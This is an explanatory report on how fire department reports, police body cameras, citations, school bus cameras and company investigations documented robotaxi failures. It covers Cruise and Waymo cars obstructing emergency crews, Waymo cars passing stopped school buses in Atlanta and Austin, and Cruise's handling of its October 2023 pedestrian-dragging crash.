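### The hearing and vote of August 2023

The local news site Mission Local published the first 15 reports on 1 May 2023. Cruise told Mission Local (2023) that it was constantly improving its technology and had "a great relationship" with the fire department. A fire official agreed that the companies had made every effort to be good partners but said "they do not have a good product". By 8 August the department had documented 55 cases, and Mission Local published those too.

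The CPUC was about to decide whether Cruise and Waymo could charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 7 August it held a public meeting on how the cars behaved around emergency crews. The city's fire, police and transport officials set out its case in their slides (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), in *CPUC Status Conference*).

The CPUC had asked how many times driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly in San Francisco. The officials answered that they didn't know, because the companies did not disclose it. As an example, they showed a blacked-out page from Cruise's answers to NHTSA. They did have a log of almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless service began, "likely a fraction" of the real number. About 50 of the entries were written fire department reports from 2023. Much of the rest came from emergency calls, other city staff, news stories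 and social media.

Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson told the commissioners that it was not her department's job "to babysit their vehicles". The city wanted robotaxi service to expand in steps, each depending on data the public could see.

Waymo answered that it had trained 2,500 first responders, more than 900 of them in San Francisco's police and fire departments, and that crews could reach the company through a dedicated phone line or the car's intercom. Cruise pointed to its training sessions and videos, and to the plan it had filed with the DMV for dealing with emergency crews.

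City officials replied that the training did not address the problems crews were having, and that a traffic officer cannot leave a junction to discuss one car with a remote adviser. They added that both companies had blamed some of the incidents on errors by their own remote advisers.

The fire reports also show how the contact lines worked. When a Cruise car drove up to a parked fire truck on 28 July, the crew put a traffic cone on the car's bonnet and rang the company's emergency number. The call took five minutes, and an employee arrived about seven minutes later. That is very slow if the car is blocking an ambulance, though it may be reasonable for a breakdown.

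On 10 August the CPUC granted both permits anyway. The city asked it to suspend the decision and later to rehear the case. After several incidents in mid-August, including a collision with a fire truck on its way to a call, Cruise agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet.

The most direct practical change was that the city began sending the companies alerts with the location of each active fire and a distance to keep from it. SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023), presented to the county transportation authority's board that October, describes these alerts. Cruise and Waymo also reported software improvements. City officials thought it was too early to tell whether any of these changes worked.

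The reports helped the city describe the problem precisely enough to request specific remedies, although they did not stop the expansion. California's 2026 rules include several of those remedies. Emergency officials can now order companies to clear their cars from an area within two minutes, and crews must have access to a manual override.

### How far to trust the reports

A fire report is usually easier to check than a passer-by's clip. Many reports include the department's incident number and the time to the minute, and often a number plate or the name painted on the car, such as "Tap Dance". A regulator could use these details to find the trip in the company's logs. The report's writer also knows what the crew was trying to do. On video, the Cruise car on Pine Street would have looked like any car stuck behind a fire engine, and only the report records that a ladder truck needed the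 space.

Crews also record incidents that nobody would post online. In May 2023 a Cruise car sat behind a battalion chief's vehicle for 20 minutes at a building alarm, then pulled out and narrowly missed a firefighter. A passer-by would have had to film for 20 minutes to catch the near miss. Because the reports are public records, journalists could request all of them at once and look for patterns.

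But the reports depend on crews who have more urgent things to do. One officer apologised for filing six days late, having forgotten about two Cruise cars while dealing with an alarm and a broken sprinkler. Others wrote that they had no time to get a plate number. In eight of the released reports, a robotaxi obstructed or endangered Truck 3. None describes this happening to Engine 3, which works the same streets and which Nicholson and colleagues called the busiest engine in the nation. Its officers probably didn't fill in the form, though Engine 3 may have avoided such incidents.

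Uneven reporting also makes trends hard to identify. Reports became more frequent after a senior officer told battalion chiefs to collect them, and Mission Local acknowledged that the rise might reflect more incidents, more paperwork or both. The file also contains duplicates. For example, Engine 18's crew reported hitting a parked car after a Cruise robotaxi distracted its spotter, then had to submit the report again on the new form. Counting forms therefore overstates the number of incidents in the file, even though the file omits many others.

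The department was not neutral either. It was campaigning against the companies' permits, and one remark in the file suggests a formal letter asking the state to end the programme. Its conclusions therefore call for caution, especially about the ambulance, but there is less reason to doubt the basic facts, which crews recorded within days and the companies could have contradicted from their own data.

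A bigger problem is that human drivers also block fire engines, and the file doesn't show how often. A few reports do compare robotaxis with human drivers directly. On Lincoln Way, every human driver stopped for the officer in the road while Engine 18 was reversing, but the Cruise car kept coming. These cases show robotaxis failing in situations people could handle, but they can't show which group causes more delay per mile.

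### Body cameras

A police body camera can record an encounter with a robotaxi even if the officer never has time to write about it. On 9 February 2023, after a fatal explosion and fire in San Francisco's Sunset District, an officer's camera filmed a Waymo creeping towards a fire hose. The officer shouted at it to stay and put a lit flare in front of it, but it kept moving. Officers eventually shifted the car into park.

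A similar incident in Dallas drew more attention. On 28 May 2026, a gas explosion at an apartment complex killed three people. As fire trucks were arriving, Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda found an empty Waymo stopped sideways across a nearby street. The footage became public a week later, according to Audacy's *Dallas County deputy constable manually moves Waymo to aid fire trucks*.

The video shows Banda telling the car to go forward and reaching in to grab the steering wheel before the car connects him to a remote assistant. He explains there is a fire round the corner. More than 30 seconds later, the assistant says the system seems to have a problem. When Banda offers to move the car himself, the assistant first asks for his agency and badge number. Banda then gets in and drives it out of the way. KERA News verified the video and reported in *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder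 was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) that the whole exchange took about three and a half minutes.

Waymo said the car had been making a three-point turn and yielding to passing traffic when Banda approached, and that the street "remained clear" throughout. KERA News wrote that the car had blocked the street, while Fox 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* said in its text only that the car "appeared to be blocking" the way. Waymo and the news reports could both be partly right, since a gap wide enough for a car may be too narrow for a fire engine. The car's cameras would show how wide the gap was.

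The sound is the most valuable part of the recording because it captures the conversation with remote assistance and its length. It recorded a delay caused by the company's procedure as well as the driving software. The public still depends on the police to release such footage or on a journalist to request it.

In March a bystander filmed another Waymo blocking an ambulance on its way to a deadly shooting in Austin. In a July letter to the industry, NHTSA complained of cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or did not respond properly to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. San Francisco's crews and police officers had recorded all of these problems in 2023.

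According to Carrier Management (2026), the letter called this a "functional insufficiency", which treats it as a shortcoming of the vehicle and not just bad luck at a chaotic scene. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* said the agency would meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and would use its enforcement powers against those who failed to address significant safety concerns.

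### A ticket for a car with no driver

Parking tickets are another official record of robotaxi behaviour, and a simple one, because an officer can ticket a car even if it's empty. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) used city data to count 589 tickets for Waymo's cars in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026. Waymo's service grew greatly over that period, so the figures don't show that its cars became worse at parking.

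Moving violations were harder to cite because California police could only give a citation for bad driving to a licensed person. In 2025, police in San Bruno watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and had nobody to cite. A state law, Assembly Bill 1777, created a substitute, the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which officers have been able to issue since 1 July 2026. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains the procedure.

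After stopping a robotaxi for an alleged traffic violation, a police officer writes a notice and leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers. The officer may first tell the company's remote operator that the notice is coming. If a company employee has come to the scene, the officer can hand over the notice in person. If there was no traffic stop, the notice goes to an address the company has given in its plan for dealing with first responders.

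The officer can also mark the notice for priority review if there are reasonable grounds to believe the driving put others at risk of injury. The company then has 24 hours from receiving the notice to send it to the DMV, instead of the usual 72. A company that misses the deadline could have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

The DMV reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't correct the problem or keeps breaking the rules, the department can restrict or suspend its permit, a spokesman said in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times article. The DMV used this kind of power in November, when it changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways.

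A person who fails to yield to a fire engine in California pays $490 and gets a point on their licence, whereas a notice carries no fine under the DMV's memo. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (2026) therefore overstated the similarity when it described the notices as mirroring the consequences that human drivers face. A notice could cost a company far more than any fine, but only if the DMV acts against the company's permit.

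The procedure also relies on the company to send the DMV any notice issued against it. The company has good reason to comply, since the police know which notices they have written and could tell the DMV if one were missing. Only a "peace officer" can issue a notice. That includes police officers and sheriff's deputies but generally not firefighters, so the fire crews who wrote San Francisco's reports would have to find a police officer willing to issue one. The memo is also unclear on whether an officer could issue a notice based on a bystander's video.

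The public does not know how often officers use the new power. California's DMV lists the notices among the data companies must report, but it does not appear to have published a count for the first five months. Even the Highway Patrol officers who had to block a Waymo on Interstate 280 in November are not known to have written a notice.

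## The school bus violations in Atlanta and Austin

Bystanders, passengers and fire crews record a failure only if they happen to be there, while school bus cameras run at every stop. In autumn 2025, a bystander's video of one Waymo in Atlanta prompted a federal investigation of the company's driving software. Cameras on Austin's school buses then showed how often Waymos were breaking the law there, and they kept recording violations after Waymo said it had repaired the software.

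It is illegal in every US state to pass a school bus with its stop arm out. The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the left side of the bus while red lights flash. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar that swings forward from the front bumper so that children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, according to NHTSA figures in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

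### One video from Atlanta

On 22 September 2025, a woman in Atlanta filmed a driverless Waymo going around a bus that was letting children off, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta*. The local television station WXIA-TV showed footage of the car that month (WBHM, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*). On 17 October, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE25013), the first formal stage of a federal defect investigation.

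NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes how the car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then turned briefly right to clear the corner of the bus, swung left across the front and drove down the road past the bus's entire left side. On the way it passed the crossing control arm, close to children getting off, and then the stop arm.

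The document gives "Media Reports" as the reason for the investigation and lists a single incident. The car hadn't hit anything, so Waymo had no crash to report. But NHTSA judged the likelihood of earlier similar incidents to be "high", based on its discussions with Waymo and the roughly two million miles the company's cars were driving each week.

That was a reasonable inference because the cars share their driving software, so if one drives around a stopped school bus, others will probably do so in similar conditions. It is also very unlikely that the only such incident in millions of miles happened in front of someone with a phone. But one video cannot show how many earlier incidents there were.

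Waymo said that the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and that it had kept a safe distance from the children (The Washington Times, 2025). A company spokesperson also said that the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving (TechInformed, *U.S. opens probe after Waymo driverless car passes stopped school bus*).

This may explain why the car set off. It is a less convincing explanation for the rest of the manoeuvre, because the car then drove along the side of the bus where the stop arm was out. But from one clip, an outsider could not tell whether the cause was an awkward driveway or a general fault. Finding out required more cases, which Austin already had on file.

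### How the bus cameras work

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has 519 buses. The contractor BusPatrol fitted all of them with cameras in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Each bus has several cameras to catch vehicles that pass the bus while its red lights are on.

When the system's software detects a likely violation, it sends the footage to BusPatrol. Staff there discard clips that don't appear to show an offence under Texas law and forward the rest to the school district's police. If an officer agrees that the vehicle broke the law, the district mails a citation to the registered owner.

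This procedure covers the whole exposure chain. The camera is always present, software detects violations, the number plate identifies the owner, and two sets of people check the footage before anyone gets a ticket. Passers-by usually film a vehicle because something looks odd. The bus cameras apply the same test to every vehicle that passes, including those a passer-by would ignore, so the district can count violations and compare months. It can also release the footage without asking Waymo.

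Mailing the citation to the owner also avoids the problem police had in San Bruno, where the car had no driver to cite. Atlanta's school system recorded six violations between May and 11 November 2025, and police mailed Waymo six notices, each with a $1,000 fine. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported that officers who saw a driverless car break the law in person could only write a report, because the courts had no way to process the traffic citation.

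The newspaper also obtained video of the six Atlanta cases, which showed a wider pattern than one car leaving a blocked driveway. In at least three, the Waymo crossed a double yellow line to get round the bus. In the others, it slowed or stopped briefly and then carried on.

The cameras didn't expose the problem by themselves. Austin's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymos, and the district went through its existing footage only after hearing about the case involving the woman in Atlanta, as its assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, explained in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's system handles thousands of violations a year, so a few tickets addressed to the same company would be easy to overlook.

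### Austin's count

The footage showed Waymos passing stopped buses from the first weeks of the school year, which began on 19 August 2025. On 5 November Waymo wrote to the district that it had updated its software to improve the cars' behaviour around school buses. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that they had counted 19 violations so far, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter.

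In one of those five, a Waymo drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. It then went through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped. The lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

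Waymo declined. School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026) quotes Pickford as saying that the company "disagreed with our risk assessment". The district could keep mailing tickets, but at $300 each, even two dozen would cost Waymo only $7,200.

The five violations after 5 November were weaker evidence against the update than the letter suggested. Waymo later told NHTSA that it had installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November. The last of the 19 violations took place on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so all five cars may still have been running the old software. The violations do show that Waymo had reassured the district too early.

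Violations after 17 November are a much better test of the update, because every affected car had it by then. The first came on 1 December. District police said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the Waymo passed it as students were boarding, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. That rules out the excuse that the lights had only just come on.

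In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total.

Published totals of violations in Austin vary. Education Week (2026) reported 23 for the period before the NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January, although the district had already announced 24. The dates of the individual violations largely explain the differences.

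| Violations in Austin | Running total | State of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | Not yet installed, or still being installed |
| 1 December | 20 | Complete |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | 23 | Complete |
| 12 January 2026 | 24 | Complete |
| 14 January and 25 March | 26, by addition | Complete |

Seven violations therefore have public dates after the repair was complete. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports the last one. If there were no others by then, the rate fell from about 1.5 a week to about 0.4, or slightly more excluding school holidays. That would support Waymo's January statement that it had seen "material improvement". It would also mean that the fault Waymo said it had fixed, or another that looked the same from a bus, was still occurring four months later.

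### Compared with human drivers

Waymo defended itself more broadly when it announced a recall in December, saying it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The camera system should make it possible to test this claim, since it records human drivers as well as Waymo's cars.

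The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles by January, so Waymo's 24 were about one in 300. Pickford conceded that this seemed "a small drop in the bucket". But about 98% of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second, he told FOX 7 Austin, while Waymo kept receiving them.

Neither figure shows whether Waymo's cars did better than other drivers, because that depends on their share of the traffic that meets stopped school buses. If they accounted for one in 100 of those encounters, they did better than other drivers, but if they accounted for only one in 1,000, they did considerably worse. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number needed to make this comparison, which is how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus.

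The 98% figure is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a company with a fleet on the road all day will meet far more buses than any one resident. Pickford still had a point, because a person who gets a $300 ticket usually learns from it, and a robotaxi company ought to be able to correct its whole fleet at once. The repeated violations suggest that Waymo had not found all the causes or that the causes were hard to fix.

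### What Waymo found in its software

On 24 November Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about the district's letter. In the email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), she asked whether Waymo had stopped driving during school hours or planned to, whether it had a suitable software fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix. Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and the company filed it on 10 December.

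Waymo owned all 3,067 recalled vehicles and had already updated them over the air, so none had to go to a garage. The federal form Waymo completed for the recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), put on the public record the defect, its cause and when Waymo said it had finished the repair.

The fault came from a feature Waymo designed to keep its cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September most of the fleet was using it.

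With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to make room, although the stop arm was still out. The update made the software prioritize staying stopped for the bus over making room.

The bus cameras showed Waymos slowing or stopping, waiting and then driving on, but only Waymo's own records showed that the cars were making way for the bus.

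The camera records suggest that Waymo's explanation does not cover all the cases. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. By 14 November, Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 violations between them. The Atlanta cases began in May, months before the August release, so the changed predictions cannot have caused the earliest of them. Hafezizadeh also said that some Waymos in Austin had not stopped for the bus at all, whereas the recall concerned cars that were "stopped or stopping" and then moved on. Waymo may not have received or matched some of the citations, but its cars were probably passing buses for more than one reason.

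The outside records' contribution to the repair is harder to judge. In the recall report, Waymo traced the fault to an event on 22 September that its own monitoring had identified, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. The Atlanta video is from the same date, but Waymo gave no location, and NHTSA wrote that the Atlanta car had initially stopped, so these may be two different incidents.

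Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events, and on 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule. By then the video had been on television and NHTSA had opened its investigation. Waymo might have made the same fix at the same time without the video or the investigation. The decision to call the fix a recall looks more like a response to outsiders, since it came 12 days after the district's letter and eight days after Topka's question.

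### A remote assistant's answer

The NTSB opened its own investigation of the Austin violations in January 2026. In March it published a preliminary account of one of them, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. The morning was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The road had no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane next to it.

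The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. No vehicle hit anyone.

A viewer of the bus footage would probably have blamed this incident on the fault that had just prompted Waymo's recall, because in both cases a car stops, waits and leaves too early. But here the software had kept the car stopped and sent a request for help, and a human agent gave the wrong answer. The priority-vehicle update may have worked as Waymo intended. Fixing this problem would mean changing the agents' training, the pictures they see or the weight the software gives their replies.

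The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent said no. The picture may have been poor, or the agent may have looked at it too briefly. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that the cars going past the bus had prompted the Waymo's question, but the NTSB's account gives only the order of events. It is also unclear why the software needed help with flashing lights on a bright morning. Waymo said in January that it and the district had been collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests recognising the signals was part of the problem.

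Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, which gives some support to Waymo's argument about people, at least on this stretch of road. A video cropped to the Waymo would have left out the four cars that went first, so a single clip can show little about relative safety. But a wrong answer from remote assistance raises a different concern than a careless driver does, because Waymo's agents may be answering the same question about buses elsewhere, using the same screens and instructions.

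NHTSA had asked Waymo about remote assistance six weeks before this happened. It sent *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) on 3 December, with a deadline of 20 January. Among many other questions, the request asked what part remote assistance played when a car met a stopped school bus, what criteria the software or an agent could use to decide to proceed, and how Waymo had first learned of each incident.

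For incidents that did not count as crashes, NHTSA demanded all video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it, including video of any remote assistance. Waymo also had to supply a reconstruction showing the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go. A school district has no power to demand any of this, but NHTSA could use the district's footage to decide which moments to ask about.

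### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). That is nearly three quarters of the company's cars, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

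The agency said most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the update. It will assess whether the update was an adequate remedy and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If it wasn't adequate, the query could lead to a new or wider recall.

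NHTSA wrote of "a large number" of incidents but withheld from the public, as confidential, both the total and the number that came from Waymo, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the agency's filing. The filing lists only eight citations from Austin, although the school district had documented many more violations.

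Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 violations before 17 November 2025. If NHTSA included all of them, "most" means it knows of at least 26 later ones, but only seven of those have public dates. The agency may have left out some of the early cases, which would lower that minimum. Still, it probably knows of many incidents that no outsider has made public, most likely from Waymo, which had to answer the December questions. If so, even a camera on every bus in one city would have caught only a small part of the problem.

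Waymos continued to pass school buses after the update. The update may still have corrected the fault described in the recall, since a car can pass a bus for other reasons, as the one on East Oltorf Street did. The later incidents also don't show that violations became more frequent. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year has passed since the repair and Waymo's fleet has grown, so the total could easily be higher even if the rate fell. A fair test would divide the number of incidents before and after the repair by the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period. NHTSA has asked for the data to do that, at least up to December 2025.

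Waymo replied to the new query that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This fits the public record, in which the last dated violation in Austin was on 25 March. If the cars had kept violating the law at the previous autumn's rate, Austin's cameras would almost certainly have recorded some violations by November, even with the summer holidays. The statement is therefore decent evidence of improvement in Austin.

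Citation records are much weaker evidence about other cities, because a citation requires a camera or an officer, someone to review the case and a legal way to send the company a ticket. Waymo's own first known event, on 22 September 2025, produced no citation. The safety researcher Philip Koopman argued that the recorded cases were probably "the tip of an iceberg" extending to places whose buses carry no enforcement cameras (Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*). A year without citations in those places could mean that the cars committed no violations or that nobody recorded them. Austin's school district can check Waymo's claim against its own footage, but a district without cameras would have to rely on the company's account.

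## The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled. By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The public did not hear of it until 6 October, when Forbes quoted a city politician.

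Cruise's side is unusually well documented. After the DMV suspended Cruise's California permits, Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what employees had known and what they had told regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. An engineering consultancy, Exponent, analysed the crash itself. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a January filing with the CPUC. Both rely heavily on material from Cruise, and Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators.

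### What the robotaxi did

The woman had entered the crosswalk against a red light. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, where the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. About 2.9 seconds later the robotaxi, which had begun to brake only a quarter of a second earlier, hit her at 18.6 mph. Its software had tracked both her and the Nissan accurately but had not predicted that she might end up back in the robotaxi's lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

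It reached a different conclusion about the dragging. The software was supposed to make an emergency stop after a serious collision, but pull over after a milder one to avoid blocking traffic. It chose between the two based partly on where the impact had occurred. Just before the collision, the laser sensors that supplied this information could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

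The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again and reached 7.7 mph. Its left rear wheel then began turning at a different speed from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after it had first touched the pedestrian. Without that signal, the car could have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block while it looked for a place to stop.

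In the Los Angeles Times' *Cruise sidelines entire U.S. robotaxi fleet to focus on rebuilding ‘public trust’* (2023), Princeton engineer Alain Kornhauser suggested that Cruise could mount a camera to check under the car, although one of the car's cameras already had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs without identifying them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) proposes a simpler safeguard, making a robotaxi wait for remote confirmation before it moves after hitting a pedestrian. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had struck something and would not have driven on without checking.

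The Nissan's driver is therefore mostly to blame for the first injuries, and Cruise's software for the dragging. Each of the early public accounts left out either the Nissan driver's role or the dragging.

### The first headlines left out the Nissan

Firefighters found the woman under the robotaxi's left rear axle and lifted the car off her with hydraulic tools. The fire department then announced that rescuers had found a woman "pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle". That was true, but the department did not mention the other car, a Nissan. According to Quinn Emanuel, the first news articles also left out the Nissan and blamed the Cruise car for the collision.

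Some headlines left out the human driver even after that driver's role was known. Silverman's *Woman Trapped Under Driverless Car in San Francisco Suffers Life-Threatening Injuries* reported Cruise's statement that a human driver had hit the woman first, but the headline named only the driverless car. Other reports were more careful from the start. The Los Angeles Times' *Woman hospitalized after a car hits her* (2023) drew on the fire department's news release but still told readers that two cars had hit her.

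The fire department had little information about the crash. Its spokesman, Justin Schorr, said that a driver can usually tell the crew how long a person has been under a car, but here "there was no driver, no witnesses". He added that Cruise's technology had given the police more information than they have for most collisions (Firehouse's *San Francisco Firefighters Rescue Woman Trapped Under Driverless Car* (2023)). Cruise's footage shows bystanders looking under the car and making calls, and somebody posted video of the scene online. But people who gather after a crash can describe only what they find, in this case a woman under a robotaxi.

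Cruise could correct the mistake almost at once. Within minutes of the crash, the robotaxi had sent the company a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her sideways, but ended before the dragging. Cruise gave the police a copy as evidence of the hit-and-run, in exchange for permission to take the robotaxi, which held the complete recording, back to the company's premises. The police might otherwise have impounded it.

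The correction came quickly. The police said that a car with a human driver "may have been initially involved", and by 4 October a local station attributed the collision to a hit-and-run driver in its headline (Howland, Johns and Phan, 2023, *Woman injured after being struck by SF hit-and-run driver*). In their crash report, the police found the Nissan's driver "most at fault" and also cited the woman for a traffic violation.

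Cruise was right to complain about the early coverage. The first public account blamed the wrong vehicle for the initial collision, and the best evidence of the error was in footage from Cruise's own cameras. With only outside records, the mistake might have lasted much longer.

The company also felt under attack. It had argued for months with the fire department over robotaxis that got in the way of crews, and it wanted to expand in the city. The crash drew 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 social media mentions, the biggest spike in Cruise's history. Late that night the head of government affairs complained to a colleague about being "so afraid of releasing an exonerating video", and the colleague replied that they were "under siege".

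From then on, Cruise employees focused mainly on who had hit the woman first. The answer was clear and favoured the company. This focus also made the seconds after the robotaxi's first stop seem like a side issue.

### What Cruise knew by morning

Cruise's field staff reached the scene within 10 to 15 minutes. One contractor took more than 100 photos and videos, including long shots of a trail of blood. The contractor had seen blood and skin two to three car lengths from the robotaxi and had some understanding of what that meant. Cruise told the contractor to bring the phone in and not to post the images in the usual chat channel. The contractor believed the instructions were meant to protect the woman's privacy.

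The photos were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened it starting at 5:11 a.m., but its records do not show who looked at the photos.

Remote assistance staff in Arizona may have known even sooner. When a Cruise employee interviewed them more than a week later, one remembered that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another remembered seeing the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either person and did not rely on their accounts. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) gives the accounts more weight and concludes that the remote team seemed to know of the dragging "essentially immediately", while the crisis team had to work it out for itself. Either way, Cruise could have asked the remote staff that night, and there is no sign that it did.

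At 12:15 a.m. Cruise held an online meeting with more than 140 invitees, largely about how to rebut the press. A minute later its communications staff, who did not yet know about the dragging, drafted a line for reporters: "The AV came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." At 12:53 a.m. the company published a statement that described the Nissan's role and ended its account of the crash with the robotaxi braking hard.

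Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, wanted to show the media only the four seconds in which the Nissan hit the woman. Employees told Quinn Emanuel that he wanted to spare viewers the sight of her injuries. Cruise instead showed reporters a 14-second clip, slowed down to last 21 seconds. Quinn Emanuel found that the clip stopped just before the robotaxi hit her. The Los Angeles Times wrote that it ended with the robotaxi sitting motionless, but the newspaper had declined to watch it because Cruise would not let it publish the footage. ABC News, which did watch the footage, describes nothing after the woman landed in the robotaxi's path, which fits Quinn Emanuel's account better.

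At 2:14 a.m., a 45-second video showing the dragging, from nine of the robotaxi's cameras, was ready on Cruise's servers. Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28 a.m., when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, was the first to work out what had happened, using remote assistance data. At 3:45 a.m., Wood posted in the crisis chat channel, which had 77 employees in it, that the robotaxi had driven forward another one to two car lengths after stopping beside the Nissan. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the vehicle while it moved, and Wood answered, "I believe so".

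Wood's finding came up at a 6 a.m. crisis meeting of more than 100 people. During the meeting, the chief operating officer sent the news to Vogt and other senior leaders. Vogt asked in reply whether Cruise should simulate what its robotaxi would have done in the Nissan's place, and said the result might be "quite powerful". Even after learning that its car had moved again, the company was still looking for better ways to show that the Nissan was to blame.

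The senior leaders met at 6:45 a.m., discussed whether to correct the public statement, and decided not to. According to one participant, they reasoned that "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Another employee summarised the mood as leaning towards not sharing "unless we're backed into a corner".

Cruise's communications staff kept showing the short video and giving out the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, although senior members of the team now knew that the car had moved again. CNBC, Engadget and ABC News published versions of the line. ABC's article, *Woman gets pinned under driverless car after being hit by other vehicle* (Deliso, 2023), reported it as Cruise's statement and also described the footage. Cruise did not drop the line until 13 October, when a company lawyer wrote, "I don't think we can say this."

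The robotaxi did come to a complete stop, but for less than a tenth of a second. Any reader would have taken the line to mean that it stayed stopped.

Cruise published its correction about the Nissan less than three and a half hours after the crash, but took three weeks to correct its own account.

### Letting the video speak for itself

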